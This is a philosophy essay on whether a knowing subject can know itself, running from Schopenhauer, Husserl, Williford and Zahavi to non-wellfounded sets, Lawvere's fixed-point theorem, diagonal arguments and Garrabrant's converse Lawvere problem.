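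Schopenhauer's argument, in *On the Fourfold Root of the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, does not rely on the theory of intuition. The relevant chapter appeared online in English as *On the Fourth Class of Objects for the Subject* (2022). He agrees that people are conscious of themselves, but thinks they find only their own willing. He writes that "there is no cognition of the cognizing", because to cognize its own cognizing, the subject would have to separate itself from that cognizing and yet go on cognizing.

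One might object that people know that they know things. Schopenhauer answers that "I know that I cognize" means no more than "I cognize", and he challenges anyone who thinks these are two things to try having one without the other. The challenge is good, but it damages his own case. If knowing that one cognizes is just cognizing, then everyone who cognizes already knows that she does, without any separation between knower and known. Schopenhauer could reply that this inseparable awareness is not really cognition. But his only reason for saying so is that cognition requires separation, which is what he set out to show.

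The German philosopher Paul Natorp argued in 1888 that the "I" is the point to which all the contents of consciousness relate, so it cannot itself be one of them. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, objected in the *Logical Investigations* (1900–1901) that discussing such an "I" makes it an object of thought. Rybak (2020) examines the assumptions behind this dispute and what may have led Husserl to reconsider the "pure I" in his later *Ideas*.

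Husserl's objection succeeds against the claim that the subject can never be an object of any kind, since that claim is itself about the subject. Natorp could fall back on the weaker claim that we can refer to the subject but never observe it directly, much as we can refer to the heaviest stone on the seabed without having seen it. This weaker claim covers only one way of knowing, so it falls well short of the irreflexivity premise. Natorp kept working on the question, and according to Knoppe (2025), in *Paul Natorps Allgemeine Psychologie und ihre Grenzen*, the central problem of his general psychology was how the "I think" could be represented and understood at all.

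Older philosophers often assumed that the knower and the known could be the same thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Augustine held that the mind comes to know itself through itself. In the eleventh century, Avicenna imagined a newly created person floating in a void with no working senses, and thought that this person would still be self-aware.

### Relations that things bear to themselves

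Many relations that seem to need two different things do not. The sentence "This sentence has five words" is about itself, and it is true. The word "word" applies to itself. In measurement, the basic case can even be one in which a thing measures itself.

Suppose we put a glass thermometer at 20 degrees into a cup of water at 60 degrees. It takes 5 joules to warm the thermometer by one degree and 195 to warm the water by one degree. If no heat escapes, they settle at (5 × 20 + 195 × 60) ÷ 200 = 59 degrees, and the thermometer reads 59. The liquid in the tube responds to its own temperature, and it shows the water's temperature only because the two have had time to become equal.

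Some relations are irreflexive. Nothing is taller than itself, because being taller means having a greater height, and nothing has a greater height than its own. If knowing is also irreflexive, something about knowing should explain why.

The most promising explanation is causal. A woman knows that a church bell is ringing because the ringing causes her to hear it, and if the church is 340 metres away, the sound takes about a second to reach her. If a thing must cause any act of knowing it, and nothing causes itself, then no act of knowing can know itself. This fits the modest version of the present-act claim, on which people can know what they were thinking a second ago. But the argument applies only to acts, not to people, since a singer can hear herself sing. Some knowledge also doesn't seem to be caused by the thing known. Mathematicians know that there is no largest prime number, but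 prime numbers don't seem to cause them to know it. So the causal argument helps only if an act's awareness of itself would have to be caused by its object, as hearing a bell is, and those who believe in such awareness deny this.

### Acts that are aware of themselves

The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano held that someone who hears a trumpet is aware of the sound and incidentally aware of hearing it, and that this is one mental act with two objects. Uriah Kriegel has developed a modern "self-representational" theory of this kind. According to the review of his book *Subjective Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kriegel argues that we are aware of all our conscious states, that this awareness is a form of representation, and that each conscious state represents itself.

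The main rival is higher-order theory, on which a state is conscious because another state represents it. But the higher state might represent a visual experience that does not exist, and then it is hard to say what is conscious. Williford, in *Representationalisms, Subjective Character, and Self-Acquaintance* (2015), points out that a state that represents itself cannot have this problem, because it must exist to represent anything. Such a state can still represent itself wrongly.

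Williford also worked on the projective model of consciousness, but he thinks self-representation is too easy to achieve to explain consciousness. He borrows an example from Ruth Millikan, in which the splash of a beaver's tail represents, among other things, the time at which it occurs, though the splash is not conscious. He also notes that people can represent things that do not exist, such as a pink rat. If they merely represented their own consciousness, they might be wrong to think they had any, which he finds absurd. He therefore prefers "acquaintance", a direct awareness that requires its object to exist.

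For Williford, the subject of this awareness is the episode of consciousness itself. When someone tastes coffee while looking at a blue sky, the episode is acquainted with the taste, the blue and itself, whereas the taste and the blue are not acquainted with anything. Williford therefore thinks Hume failed to find a self because he was looking for one more item alongside the tastes and colours, when the subject is more like the whole they belong to. Like acquaintance, the relation of part to whole can be reflexive, since in the standard theory everything is a part of itself.

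The difficulty is that people are not episodes. Williford admits that he has met "incredulous stares", and answers that "I" normally refers to a long history of connected episodes. That is reasonable, but it changes what the theory can prove. The Perry who knew that he was making a mess was a person who had been alive for years, not a single episode. If knowers are people, an episode that is aware of itself is not yet a knower that knows itself. The irreflexivity premise does fail if knowers are episodes, but a Humean may then feel that the subject has disappeared as well.

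Strawson argues in *Self-awareness* (2022) that every experience has its subject as an object. He reasons that to have an experience is to experience having it, that having it is a property of the subject, and that to experience a property of a thing is to experience that thing. He concludes that the subject experiences itself in every experience. On his view, this is true even of sea-snails, if they have experiences, and it requires no thought about "me".

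A common reply is that people do not experience their experiencing, just as dancers do not dance their dancing. Strawson insists that they do, because "experiencing experiencing" describes the same thing as "experiencing". This also removes the worry that each experience would require another, without end. But if the two phrases describe the same thing, it is hard to see how experiencing one's experiencing could give the subject an object. Strawson uses "object" for anything that awareness is awareness of, and the "of" in "the experience of having a headache" may not express a relation between two things, any more than the "of" in "the city of Paris" does. He himself says that many of the apparent disagreements in this debate are terminological.

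### A set that is its own only member

An act of awareness that is aware of itself may sound incoherent. If the act contains both the blue of the sky and itself, then the act inside it also contains the blue and itself, and so on without end. Standard set theory excludes collections like this because its Foundation Axiom rules out endless chains in which each set contains the next, and a set that contained itself would produce such a chain.

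Marco Forti and Furio Honsell first formulated an alternative in 1983, and a 1988 book by Peter Aczel made it widely known as the Anti-Foundation Axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-wellfounded Set Theory* (2008) explains it with graphs, which are dots with arrows between them. To "decorate" a graph, you assign each dot a set whose members are exactly the sets assigned to the dots its arrows point to. A dot with no outgoing arrows gets the empty set. Under the axiom, every graph has exactly one decoration.

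A dot whose only arrow leads back to itself gets a set, usually called Ω, whose only member is Ω. Two dots can model an act that is aware of itself and of the sky. The first dot, which stands for the act, has one arrow leading back to itself and one leading to the second dot, which stands for the sky. The second dot has no arrows leading out of it, so it gets the empty set. The first gets a set with exactly two members, itself and the empty set. Written out, the nesting in this set never ends, but the two dots and two arrows determine it completely. The equation x = ½x + 1 is circular in a similarly harmless way, since x appears on both sides and must be 2.

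This does not introduce any contradiction that was not there already. Mathematicians can replace the new sets with graphs that have one marked dot, and count two graphs as the same if their arrows match step by step. Every axiom of the new theory then becomes a statement about graphs that ordinary set theory can prove, so a contradiction in the new theory would yield one in the old. Russell's paradox does not return either, because it requires a set of all the sets that are not members of themselves, and neither theory has such a set.

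Williford published a model of self-representing states based on these sets in 2006, and returned to the idea in an essay in *Senses of Self* (2019). There he argues that consciousness has a circular structure that we cannot analyse away. He pictures consciousness as a particular instance of a relation, which relates to itself and to something else, rather than as a thing that reaches round to touch itself.

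The two-dot model shows that line 2 of the original argument does not follow from line 1, because the things the act is aware of in the model include the act itself. A much simpler model would also show this, such as a list of who trusts whom in which Ana trusts herself. Ordinary set theory allows such a list. The unusual sets are needed only for the stronger idea that an act can contain itself.

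But formal consistency doesn't establish that something is possible. In formal logic, "taller than" is just another relation, and there are consistent models in which something bears that relation to itself. But nothing is taller than itself, because of what "taller" means. The meaning of "know" might impose a similar restriction that set theory would not reveal. Kant complains in a footnote about philosophers who think they have established a new possibility once they can challenge others to find a contradiction in it.

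The model also fails to distinguish self-awareness from mutual awareness between two acts. If two acts are each aware only of the other, their graph has two dots with an arrow from each to the other. Assigning Ω to both dots satisfies the rule, and the axiom allows only one decoration, so both acts are Ω. If an act is just the set of what it is aware of, then two acts aware only of each other are the same as one act aware only of itself. Adding something to each act, such as a different colour, would distinguish them, but the sets alone do not explain what makes awareness *self*-awareness.

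### Self-awareness without an object

Dan Zahavi and other phenomenologists reject the assumption, shared by Kant's followers and the self-representationalists, that to be aware of oneself is to have oneself as an object. They start from what they call pre-reflective self-consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is present whenever someone consciously perceives, thinks or feels thirsty, and it is different from inspecting one's experiences or recognising oneself in a mirror. For example, a man shelling peas who is asked what he is doing can answer at once without checking, although until then he was attending only to the peas.

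The main argument is a regress that Shoemaker and others described. Suppose a birdwatcher could know that she sees a canary only by noticing someone who sees a canary and identifying that person as herself. To make that identification, she would already need to know something about herself, perhaps that she is wearing a green hat. If she could know this only by noticing someone in a green hat and identifying that person as herself, she would need to know something else first, and so on without end. So some self-knowledge must come without identification. Zahavi, in *Inner Time-Consciousness and Pre-reflective Self-Awareness*, notes that critics who argue this way mainly target the claim that there is no self-awareness before reflection.

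The regress is a good argument against treating all self-awareness as recognition, but it does not rule out that self-awareness is a relation. Williford's relation of acquaintance would stop the regress just as well, because an episode directly acquainted with itself does not have to pick itself out from anything else.

Closer To Truth's *Zahavi's Pre-Reflective For-Me-Ness* presents Zahavi's positive view, on which an experience has its own "self-manifestation", a basic feature that is not a relation to anything. It illustrates the view with Mick and Mack, who stare at the same blank wall and have experiences that are exactly alike in quality. Zahavi holds that each subject's own experience is still present to that subject in a way that the other's is not. Williford thinks it is a mistake to confuse this feature with whose experience it is. People do not find a label in their experiences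 naming the person who has them.

Some who reject the object model also give up the subject. Zahavi's *Self and Consciousness* reports that Dieter Henrich and Ulrich Pothast thought any awareness of oneself *as a self* would turn the self back into an object. Hume could have accepted the kind of view they favour, on which consciousness is acquainted with itself anonymously, without being aware of a self.

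If Zahavi is right, Kant and Schopenhauer were correct that the subject is not an object in its own act, and the self-representationalists were also correct that the subject is not hidden from itself. On his view, the subject is not an object because basic self-awareness does not involve two roles, knower and known, rather than because the knower has to be different from what it knows. Line 1 therefore does not apply to basic self-awareness.

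It is less clear whether this awareness amounts to *knowledge*. Knowledge is usually of something, or that something is so, and an awareness with no object seems to be neither. Zahavi could say that this awareness lets the man with the peas answer straight away, and that his answer is knowledge. But the answer "I am shelling peas" has an object, the man himself. Gennaro, in *The 'of' of Intentionality and the 'of' of Acquaintance*, argues that a version of higher-order theory can account for many of the features that philosophers ascribe to pre-reflective awareness, without any special kind of acquaintance. In the usual form of that theory, one mental state represents another, never itself, but the person who has both states is still aware of herself. So even if the irreflexivity premise is true of single acts, it does not prevent people from knowing themselves.

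## Lawvere's fixed-point theorem and the diagonal argument

The argument that knower and known must be different things works only by assuming its conclusion. Diagonal arguments start by allowing each thing to represent itself along with everything else, which that argument ruled out, and then derive a limit on how much the whole collection can represent. A proof that no subject can represent itself completely (the self-description claim) would most naturally take this form.

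In "Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories" (1969), William Lawvere showed that many of these arguments share a single pattern. He worked in category theory, which studies mathematical objects through the functions allowed between them. His theorem also has a version for ordinary sets that can be proved in a few lines.

### The theorem and its proof

As before, g(x, y) is the answer that x assigns to y. Let A be the collection of things that give answers, and Y the collection of possible answers. Lawvere's theorem is that if the members of A represent every function from A to Y, then every function from Y to Y has a fixed point.

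1. Suppose that the members of A represent every function from A to Y.
2. Take any function f from Y to Y.
3. Define a function h by h(x) = f(g(x, x)). In words, find the answer that x assigns to itself, and apply f to it.
4. Since h is a function from A to Y, some member b of A represents it. So g(b, x) = h(x) for every x in A.
5. Since this holds for every x, it holds for b itself, and g(b, b) = h(b).
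6. By the definition of h, h(b) = f(g(b, b)).
7. So g(b, b) = f(g(b, b)), which means that f sends g(b, b) to itself.

Mathematicians mostly use the theorem's contrapositive. If the possible answers are yes and no, the function "not" has no fixed point. The supposition in line 1 must then be false, so no scheme represents every yes-or-no property of its own states.

Allowing more possible answers does not help, because any collection with at least two members has a function that sends each member to a different one. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* proves that for ordinary sets, line 1 holds only when A has at least one member and Y has exactly one. Every question would then have the same answer. The blog Mathematics and Computation (2019) therefore recommends looking for interesting cases outside ordinary sets, in settings with fewer functions to represent.

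### A table with a missing row

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each list which colleagues they would trust with the office keys, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. Ana writes 101, Ben writes 001 and Cleo writes 110.

| | About Ana | About Ben | About Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's list | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| Ben's list | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| Cleo's list | 1 | 1 | **0** |

The diagonal, in bold, holds each person's answer about themselves. It reads 100, and reversing every answer gives 011. Nobody wrote 011, because it differs from Ana's list in the answer about Ana, from Ben's in the answer about Ben, and from Cleo's in the answer about Cleo. It picks out Ben and Cleo, the people who would not trust themselves with the keys, and no list picks out exactly those two. The table would look the same if Ana, Ben and Cleo were three states of one machine.

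Three lists cannot cover eight patterns, so we already knew that some were missing. The diagonal argument identifies one of them, and it also works for infinite collections, where counting is less straightforward.

Adding the missing row does not complete the table. If Dan joins the firm and writes 011 for the others and 1 for himself, the diagonal becomes 1001. Its reverse is 0110, which differs from Dan's list in the last place. Every scheme misses some pattern, but the missing pattern depends on the scheme. If Ana had written 011 in the original table, the diagonal would have been 000, and nobody would have written its reverse, 111.

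The argument does not need anyone's answer about themselves. In *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, Yanofsky proves a more general version, which changes one answer in each row, using a different column each time. Changing Ana's answer about Ben, Ben's about Cleo and Cleo's about Ana gives 010, which is also missing from the table. Yanofsky asks, "Does self-reference really play a role here?", and leaves the question open. In a table like this one, the answer seems to be no, because the proof needs only a separate column for each row. The diagonal is convenient because it makes the missing pattern easy to describe.

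*From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* extends the method to a paradox about two people, in which one person's beliefs concern the other's assumptions.

### Cantor, Russell, Tarski and Turing

Yanofsky shows that several famous results follow the same steps.

Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain every set of whole numbers. Suppose a list starts with the even numbers as set 0, the primes as set 1 and the squares as set 2. We can build a missing set by including each whole number n exactly when set n does not contain it. Here 0 is even, so it stays out. But 1 is not prime and 2 is not a square, so both go in. For every n, the new set differs from set n in whether it contains n, so it is not on the list.

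Bertrand Russell's paradox replaces the numbers with sets and uses membership as the relation between them. Reversing the diagonal picks out the sets that are not members of themselves. If some set R had exactly these sets as its members, R would be a member of itself if and only if it was not, so no such set exists. Yanofsky compares this set to a village whose barber shaves exactly those villagers who do not shave themselves. People readily accept that the village does not exist, but they are more troubled that a collection can fail to form a set.

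The diagonal step in Alfred Tarski's theorem about truth is a kind of substitution. Logicians give every formula of arithmetic a code number, so that formulas about numbers can indirectly be about formulas. They can then substitute a formula's own code number into it. W. V. Quine did the same in English by appending the phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation" to its own quotation. The resulting sentence is true if and only if it is false.

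For any property that a formula of arithmetic can express, this kind of substitution produces a sentence G that is provably equivalent to the statement that G has that property. If a formula expressed truth for every sentence of the theory, we could choose the property of not being true, and G would be true if and only if it was not true. So no consistent theory of this kind can define truth for all its own sentences, although a stronger theory can define it for them. If we choose "not provable" instead, we get the sentence Kurt Gödel used in his incompleteness theorem. That sentence is not contradictory, because a sentence can be true without having a proof.

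Yanofsky's proof of the substitution step treats provably equivalent formulas as a single object. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* points out that two equivalent formulas have different code numbers, so a statement about the code number may be true for one and false for the other. Working directly with the code numbers avoids this problem.

Alan Turing's halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose that a program H could do this. Number all the programs, and write a program P that takes a number n and uses H to check whether program n stops on input n. If H reports that it does, P runs forever, and otherwise P stops. Now give P its own number as input. P stops if H reports that it will not, and runs forever if H reports that it will stop. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

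nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* quotes a later interview in which Lawvere said that the 1969 paper "demystified" the results of Gödel and Tarski by deriving them from "very simple algebra". Lawvere also objected to the publicity that Gödel's theorem had attracted outside mathematics. Yanofsky is more willing to draw a general moral, that "there will be trouble when things deal with their own properties". That is too broad. Ana deals with her own properties without any trouble when she answers a question about herself. The trouble comes only when certain conditions hold together.

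### The diagonal conditions

In its usual form, the argument that some property must go unrepresented relies on four conditions:

1. Every answer is a definite yes or no.
2. Every state assigns an answer to every state.
3. It is possible to apply each state to itself and reverse the result.
4. The states have to represent every property.

Computer programs often don't meet the requirement of an answer in every case, because some never stop. We can number all the programs that take a whole number and either output yes, output no or run forever. One of them, R, takes a number n, runs program n on input n and outputs the opposite answer. Given its own number, R starts running R on that number, which starts running R again, and so on, so it never outputs anything. This is not a contradiction, because R has no output to reverse. So a list of programs can include its own reversed diagonal, provided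 that some programs give no answer.

Merely adding a third answer would not have the same effect. People sometimes try to solve the liar paradox by calling sentences such as "This sentence is false" meaningless. Yanofsky replies with a sentence stating that it is itself false or meaningless. If it is true, it is false or meaningless, and if it is either of those, it is true. The corresponding function turns "true" into "false" and both other values into "true", so it has no fixed point. R avoids the problem because no program can do the same with silence. A program waiting for another to finish can output yes in response to silence only if it can detect that the other will never stop, and Turing proved that no program can always detect this.

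### Self-application without reversal

The logician Dana Scott developed domains, which turn this escape into a general method. The members of a domain carry different amounts of information. In the allowed functions, adding to the input never removes anything from the output, and each piece of output depends on only a finite part of the input.

*A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* works through an example with a domain whose members are sets of whole numbers. Each number also encodes an instruction. For instance, 14 means "always output 4", and 98 means "output 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2", so the set {14, 98} is a small program. Applied to {1, 2}, it gives {4, 7}. Applied to itself, it gives {4}, because {14, 98} contains neither 1 nor 2.

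Every allowed function has a set of instructions that represents it, so by the positive form of Lawvere's theorem, every allowed function has a fixed point. For example, one allowed function adds 1 to each number in the input set and then includes 0. Applied repeatedly, starting from the empty set, it gives {0}, then {0, 1}, then {0, 1, 2} and so on. These sets grow towards the set of all whole numbers, which the function leaves unchanged.

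The function most like "not" takes a set of numbers and outputs exactly the numbers missing from it. This function has no fixed point, but it is not allowed, because adding a number to the input removes that number from the output. Every member of this domain can still apply to itself, and the members represent every allowed function.

### Answers between yes and no

Suppose an answer can be any number from 0 to 1, such as a probability. Reversing v now means taking 1 − v, which leaves 0.5 unchanged. Every continuous function from this interval to itself has a fixed point. The function's graph starts on or above the line where output equals input and ends on or below that line, so it must meet the line. L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to discs, balls and their higher-dimensional counterparts.

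Continuity is needed to guarantee a fixed point. The rule "output 1 if v is at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise" is discontinuous and has none. The interval is needed too. Mathematics and Computation (2007) points out that adding 1 is a continuous function on the entire number line but has no fixed point.

*The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives an example with programs that can read each other's code and choose whether to cooperate. FairBot cooperates with the same probability as its opponent, and UnfairBot cooperates with 1 minus its opponent's probability. If the two played each other and had to make definite choices, there would be a contradiction, because their choices would have to be both the same and different. If they can randomize, each cooperates with probability 1/2.

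### Copying a state

To run a program on its own code, a computer needs the code twice, once as the program and once as the input. Roberts's *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* (2021) investigates how little of the usual mathematical setting the diagonal argument needs. The argument does not require the usual way of forming pairs, in which we can always discard one member or swap the two.

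For example, *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* considers countably infinite sets and allows only functions that never send infinitely many things to the same place. This permits copying x to make the pair (x, x), but not keeping only the first member of a pair, because infinitely many pairs have the same first member. Diagonal reasoning still works in this setting. Roberts's version still requires copying, so a setting without any suitable way to copy would block the proof. The conclusion might still hold, since three lists cannot cover eight patterns even if nobody can apply a list to the person who wrote it.

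### Representing almost everything

The proof assumes that every property is represented, but it uses this assumption only once, to guarantee that something represents h. It doesn't rule out schemes that represent any number of other properties. A scheme can even come as close as we like to representing all of them.

Suppose the states are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and state n assigns yes to state k exactly when the binary form of n has a 1 in position k, counting from 0 at the right. State 5 is 101 in binary, so it assigns yes to states 0 and 2 and no to all the others. For any property, some state assigns the right answer to all of the first million states, because every pattern of a million 0s and 1s is the binary form of some number.

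State n could assign yes to itself only if n were at least 2ⁿ, which never happens, so every entry on the diagonal is no. Reversing the diagonal gives yes everywhere, so the scheme fails to represent the property that every state has. Yet state 2^1,000,000 − 1 correctly assigns yes to each of the first million states. nLab describes a similar scheme whose answers are points on a circle. It comes arbitrarily close to every pattern of answers, but rotating the circle still has no fixed point, so close approximation is not enough for Lawvere's theorem.

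### Garrabrant's converse Lawvere problem

Every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, so Lawvere's theorem does not rule out a scheme that represents every continuous function from its own states to [0, 1]. In 2017 Garrabrant asked whether such a scheme exists, that is, whether there is a space X with a continuous function from X *onto* the collection of all continuous functions from X to [0, 1]. This is a "converse" problem because Lawvere's theorem derives the fixed-point property from the existence of such a representation.

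Garrabrant thinks of the members of X as agents, each with a policy that gives its probability of cooperating with each agent. A space of the required kind would contain an agent for every continuous policy. It would also make Brouwer's theorem for the interval a consequence of Lawvere's. Guaranteeing a true FairBot requires a stronger property, which Garrabrant calls ubiquity. Any space with this property would also solve the original problem, so if the original problem has no solution, no space has the stronger property either.

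The number line, which *Mathematics and Computation* had already considered in 2007, does not work. In any continuous scheme on the line, the states from −n to n form a bounded stretch, so there is a common limit to how quickly their answers can change between n and n + 1. For each n, we can choose a function that exceeds this limit between n and n + 1, and join these pieces into one continuous function. No state can represent it, because every state lies between −n and n for some n. This is a kind of diagonal argument, although it never uses the answer that a state assigns to itself.

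McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, argues that no space can be used to derive Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's. Lawvere's proof constructs its fixed point from the representing state, but some proofs of Brouwer's theorem give no way to construct one. McCallum tries to derive a contradiction from the existence of such a space by choosing a restricted mathematical universe that contains a continuous function on the interval but none of its fixed points.

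That step does not appear to work on an interval. To find a fixed point of a continuous function f from [0, 1] to itself, we can compare f(0.5) with 0.5, keep the half of the interval where the graph must cross the line y = x, and repeat. Either some midpoint is a fixed point, or the halving computes one to any accuracy. So a universe closed under computation that contains the function also contains one of its fixed points. The known computable functions with no computable fixed point are defined on a square.

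McCallum also offers a weaker construction that uses two different standards of closeness on the same collection of states, and says that its proof does not essentially use the requirement that a space can shrink continuously to a point. But without that requirement the proof would also apply to circles, and a circle can rotate without leaving any point fixed, so the proof must contain a mistake. Garrabrant's problem is best regarded as still open.

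Versions of the problem outside ordinary topology do have positive answers. Garrabrant notes that a true FairBot already exists among programs that use a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above or below a given number, even if the program consults the oracle. When the probability equals that number, the oracle may answer at random. Programs that use the oracle can represent every function from whole numbers to probabilities that such programs can compute.

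In *The Countable Reals*, Bauer and Hanson (2024) obtain a positive answer by changing the logic. They construct a topos, a mathematical universe with its own rules of reasoning, in which a list indexed by the whole numbers can contain every real number. Another such list contains every function from the whole numbers to the interval, so Brouwer's theorem follows from Lawvere's in this universe. But the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false, fails there.

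Bauer and Hanson's construction relies on a sequence of numbers that Joseph Miller discovered. Some numbers have two binary forms. One half, for example, is both 0.1000… and 0.0111…, so a program that reads the digits of a list may produce different results depending on which forms the list uses. Miller's sequence contains every number from 0 to 1 that a program can compute from the sequence with the same result whichever forms are used. Cantor's method therefore fails for real numbers in Bauer and Hanson's universe, but it still works for sequences of definite yes-or-no answers, written as 0s and 1s. No list contains every such sequence even there, because the diagonal proof never uses the law of excluded middle.

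## Whether the diagonal argument reaches the knowing subject

Diagonal arguments prove that if the states of a system represent properties of those same states, some property goes unrepresented. This says nothing yet about a subject. To reach the elusiveness claim, one has to connect the missing property with whoever is doing the representing. The best attempt runs roughly as follows:

1. A mind has many possible states, and each state represents some property of such states.
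2. No scheme of this kind represents every property of its own states.
3. So every mind has a remainder, a property of its states that none of its states represents.
4. The remainder is the subject.
5. So no mind represents its own subject.

Line 1 seems to claim too much. Regretting one's angry moods sorts states of mind by picking out some and leaving out others, but a headache does not seem to sort them at all. If we grant line 1 and the diagonal conditions, line 2 is a theorem and line 3 follows. No theorem supports line 4, which introduces the knowing subject.

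### Naming the remainder

Few authors state line 4 openly. More often they prove something like line 2 and then describe the remainder in words that suggest a subject.

In *Representational Incompleteness*, Spivack considers any self-model that gives, for each pair of states, how the second looks from the perspective of the first. These values form a table, and Spivack uses the diagonal argument to prove that the table always lacks some row. Spivack checked the proof with the program Lean and applies it to brains, neural networks and organisations, claiming that they all have a permanent "blind spot".

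The theorem is correct, but it is not as new as Spivack suggests. Spivack presents it as more general than Lawvere's because it does not need cartesian closed categories, but Roberts's work shows that the diagonal argument never needed them.

Spivack's slogan, that no self-model can represent its own diagonal, is also misleading. The table lacks the diagonal with every answer *changed*, but the unchanged diagonal can be a row. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each record whom they trust with the office keys, listing the three of them in that order and writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. Ana writes 100, Ben writes 101 and Cleo writes 010. Their answers about themselves are 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly Ana's list. The missing pattern is the reverse, 011. A blind spot ought to be a part of the scene that the viewer fails to see, but every answer on this diagonal is visible.

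In *Two Paths to the Same Boundary*, Spivack gives the remainder a more personal name, the "chooser". The chooser is an "adjudication operator", and the mathematical claim is that no computable function can match it on every input. The proof reduces this claim to Turing's halting problem. But the correct answers to the halting problem also form a function that no program can compute, and nobody considers that function a subject.

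*Every Mirror Has a Blind Spot* similarly uses "consciousness gap" to mean a system's failure to predict its own output. For any system with two possible outputs, whether a person or a lamp, the irreducible part of the gap is at least a quarter, because one of the four functions from the set of two outputs to itself, the one that swaps them, has no fixed point.

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) makes a different mistake. Its theorem is that a finite formal system cannot derive *at least one* proposition about its own limits. The paper concludes that no AI system can come to understand its fundamental limits without outside help, and that if consciousness requires this ability, no finite system is fully conscious. This inference generalizes from one underivable proposition to all of them. But ordinary arithmetic can prove a proposition about its own limits, namely that if it is consistent,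 it cannot prove its own consistency.

### A scheme in which every state represents itself

We can test line 4 directly by building a scheme in which self-representation is perfect. Let a system have three states, each of which represents exactly itself:

| | About state 1 | About state 2 | About state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 0 | **1** |

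The diagonal is 111, and flipping each digit gives 000, which is missing from the table. But 000 is the property that no state has. Each state picks out only itself, so no state is hidden. If this missing property were the knowing subject, the subject would be a property that nothing in the system has.

A defender may prefer a scheme in which each state represents every state except itself. The rows are then 011, 101 and 110, the diagonal is 000, and the missing property is 111, which all the states share. That sounds more like a subject, but the same machine can fit either table, depending on the rule for reading its states. It would be odd if a different reading changed the machine's subject from a property that no state has to one that every state has.

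The diagonal can pick out any property. There are 512 ways to fill in a table with three rows and three columns. Each of the eight possible properties is the reversed diagonal in exactly 64 of them, because the property fixes the three diagonal entries and leaves the other six free.

Calling the missing property "the remainder" also suggests that there is only one. Three states represent at most three of the eight properties, so at least five are missing. In the table above, the missing five are the property that no state has, the property that all three have, and the three properties that exactly two states share. A mind with ten states would miss at least 1,014 of 1,024 properties. The reversed diagonal is easy to describe, but the defender needs some reason to think that it, rather than one of the other missing properties, is the subject.

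Perhaps the defender should first say what the subject is and then show that it is missing. Suppose the subject corresponds to the property of being a state of this mind, which every state of the mind has. The theorem gives no reason to expect this property to be missing, because a scheme represents it if one state assigns yes to every state, including itself. We can do the same for any other property by choosing a state and letting it represent that property. So for any given property, some scheme represents it, even though every scheme misses at least one.

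### Thomson's theorem in two worlds

A simpler theorem comes closer to the language of seeing. Raclavský, in *The Barber Paradox*, credits it to J. F. Thomson, who published it in 1962. Applied to sight, it means that nothing sees all and only the things that do not see themselves.

Nothing can see all and only the things that do not see themselves. Suppose that x did. If x sees itself, then x is one of the things that do not see themselves. If x does not see itself, then x is one of the things that x sees. Both cases are contradictory, so there is no such x. The proof works for any relation, not only seeing, and for any collection of things, so it applies to every possible knower.

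To test whether Thomson's theorem has anything to do with the elusiveness of the knower, suppose three people in a room each look into a hand mirror and see only their own face. Everybody sees themselves, so there is no one in the group of people who do not see themselves. In this case the theorem amounts to the fact that each of the three sees someone, which is true because each sees one person.

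Without the mirrors, each person sees the other two but not themselves. "The people who do not see themselves" are now all three, so Thomson's theorem implies that nobody sees all three, which is also true. Each person does fail to see themselves, but only because we stipulated this when we removed the mirrors. The theorem also held in the room with mirrors, where everybody saw themselves, so it cannot explain why nobody does here.

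The barber story can be misread in the same way. There cannot be a barber who shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves, but this does not prevent any barber from shaving himself. As Raclavský notes, people naturally hear the description as "all and only those *others* who do not shave themselves", and such a barber is possible. Thomson's theorem rules out only the first kind of barber, whose job description is inconsistent.

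### Kripke's set of times

Saul Kripke found a paradox of this kind about a thinker and his own thoughts, which Salmon (2013) discusses in detail in *A Note on Kripke's Paradox about Time and Thought*. K is the set of times at which Kripke is thinking of exactly one set of times, and the set he is thinking of does not include the time at which he is thinking of it. At a certain moment, Kripke thinks of K.

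Suppose each moment is a whole day. On Monday, Kripke thinks only of the set {Monday, Tuesday}, which contains Monday, so Monday is not in K. On Tuesday, he thinks only of {Monday}, which does not contain Tuesday, so Tuesday is in K. On Wednesday, he thinks of K itself. Wednesday is then in K if and only if it is not in K, which is a contradiction.

Salmon concludes from Thomson's theorem that K does not exist in this case. Kripke grasps a concept on Wednesday, but no set fits it. Salmon denies that this shows there is something Kripke cannot think about, arguing that "not a single set is lost". If Kripke had thought about lunch on Wednesday instead, K would have been {Tuesday}, and a friend could have thought about it that same day.

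Suppose further that on Wednesday Kripke thinks of {Tuesday} by simply listing its member. Wednesday is not in that set, so K is {Tuesday, Wednesday}. If he thinks of {Tuesday, Wednesday} instead, K is {Tuesday}. In both cases K is a set he is not thinking of, although he could think of either set. He cannot choose the set that fits the description of K, because that description is designed to exclude whichever set he chooses.

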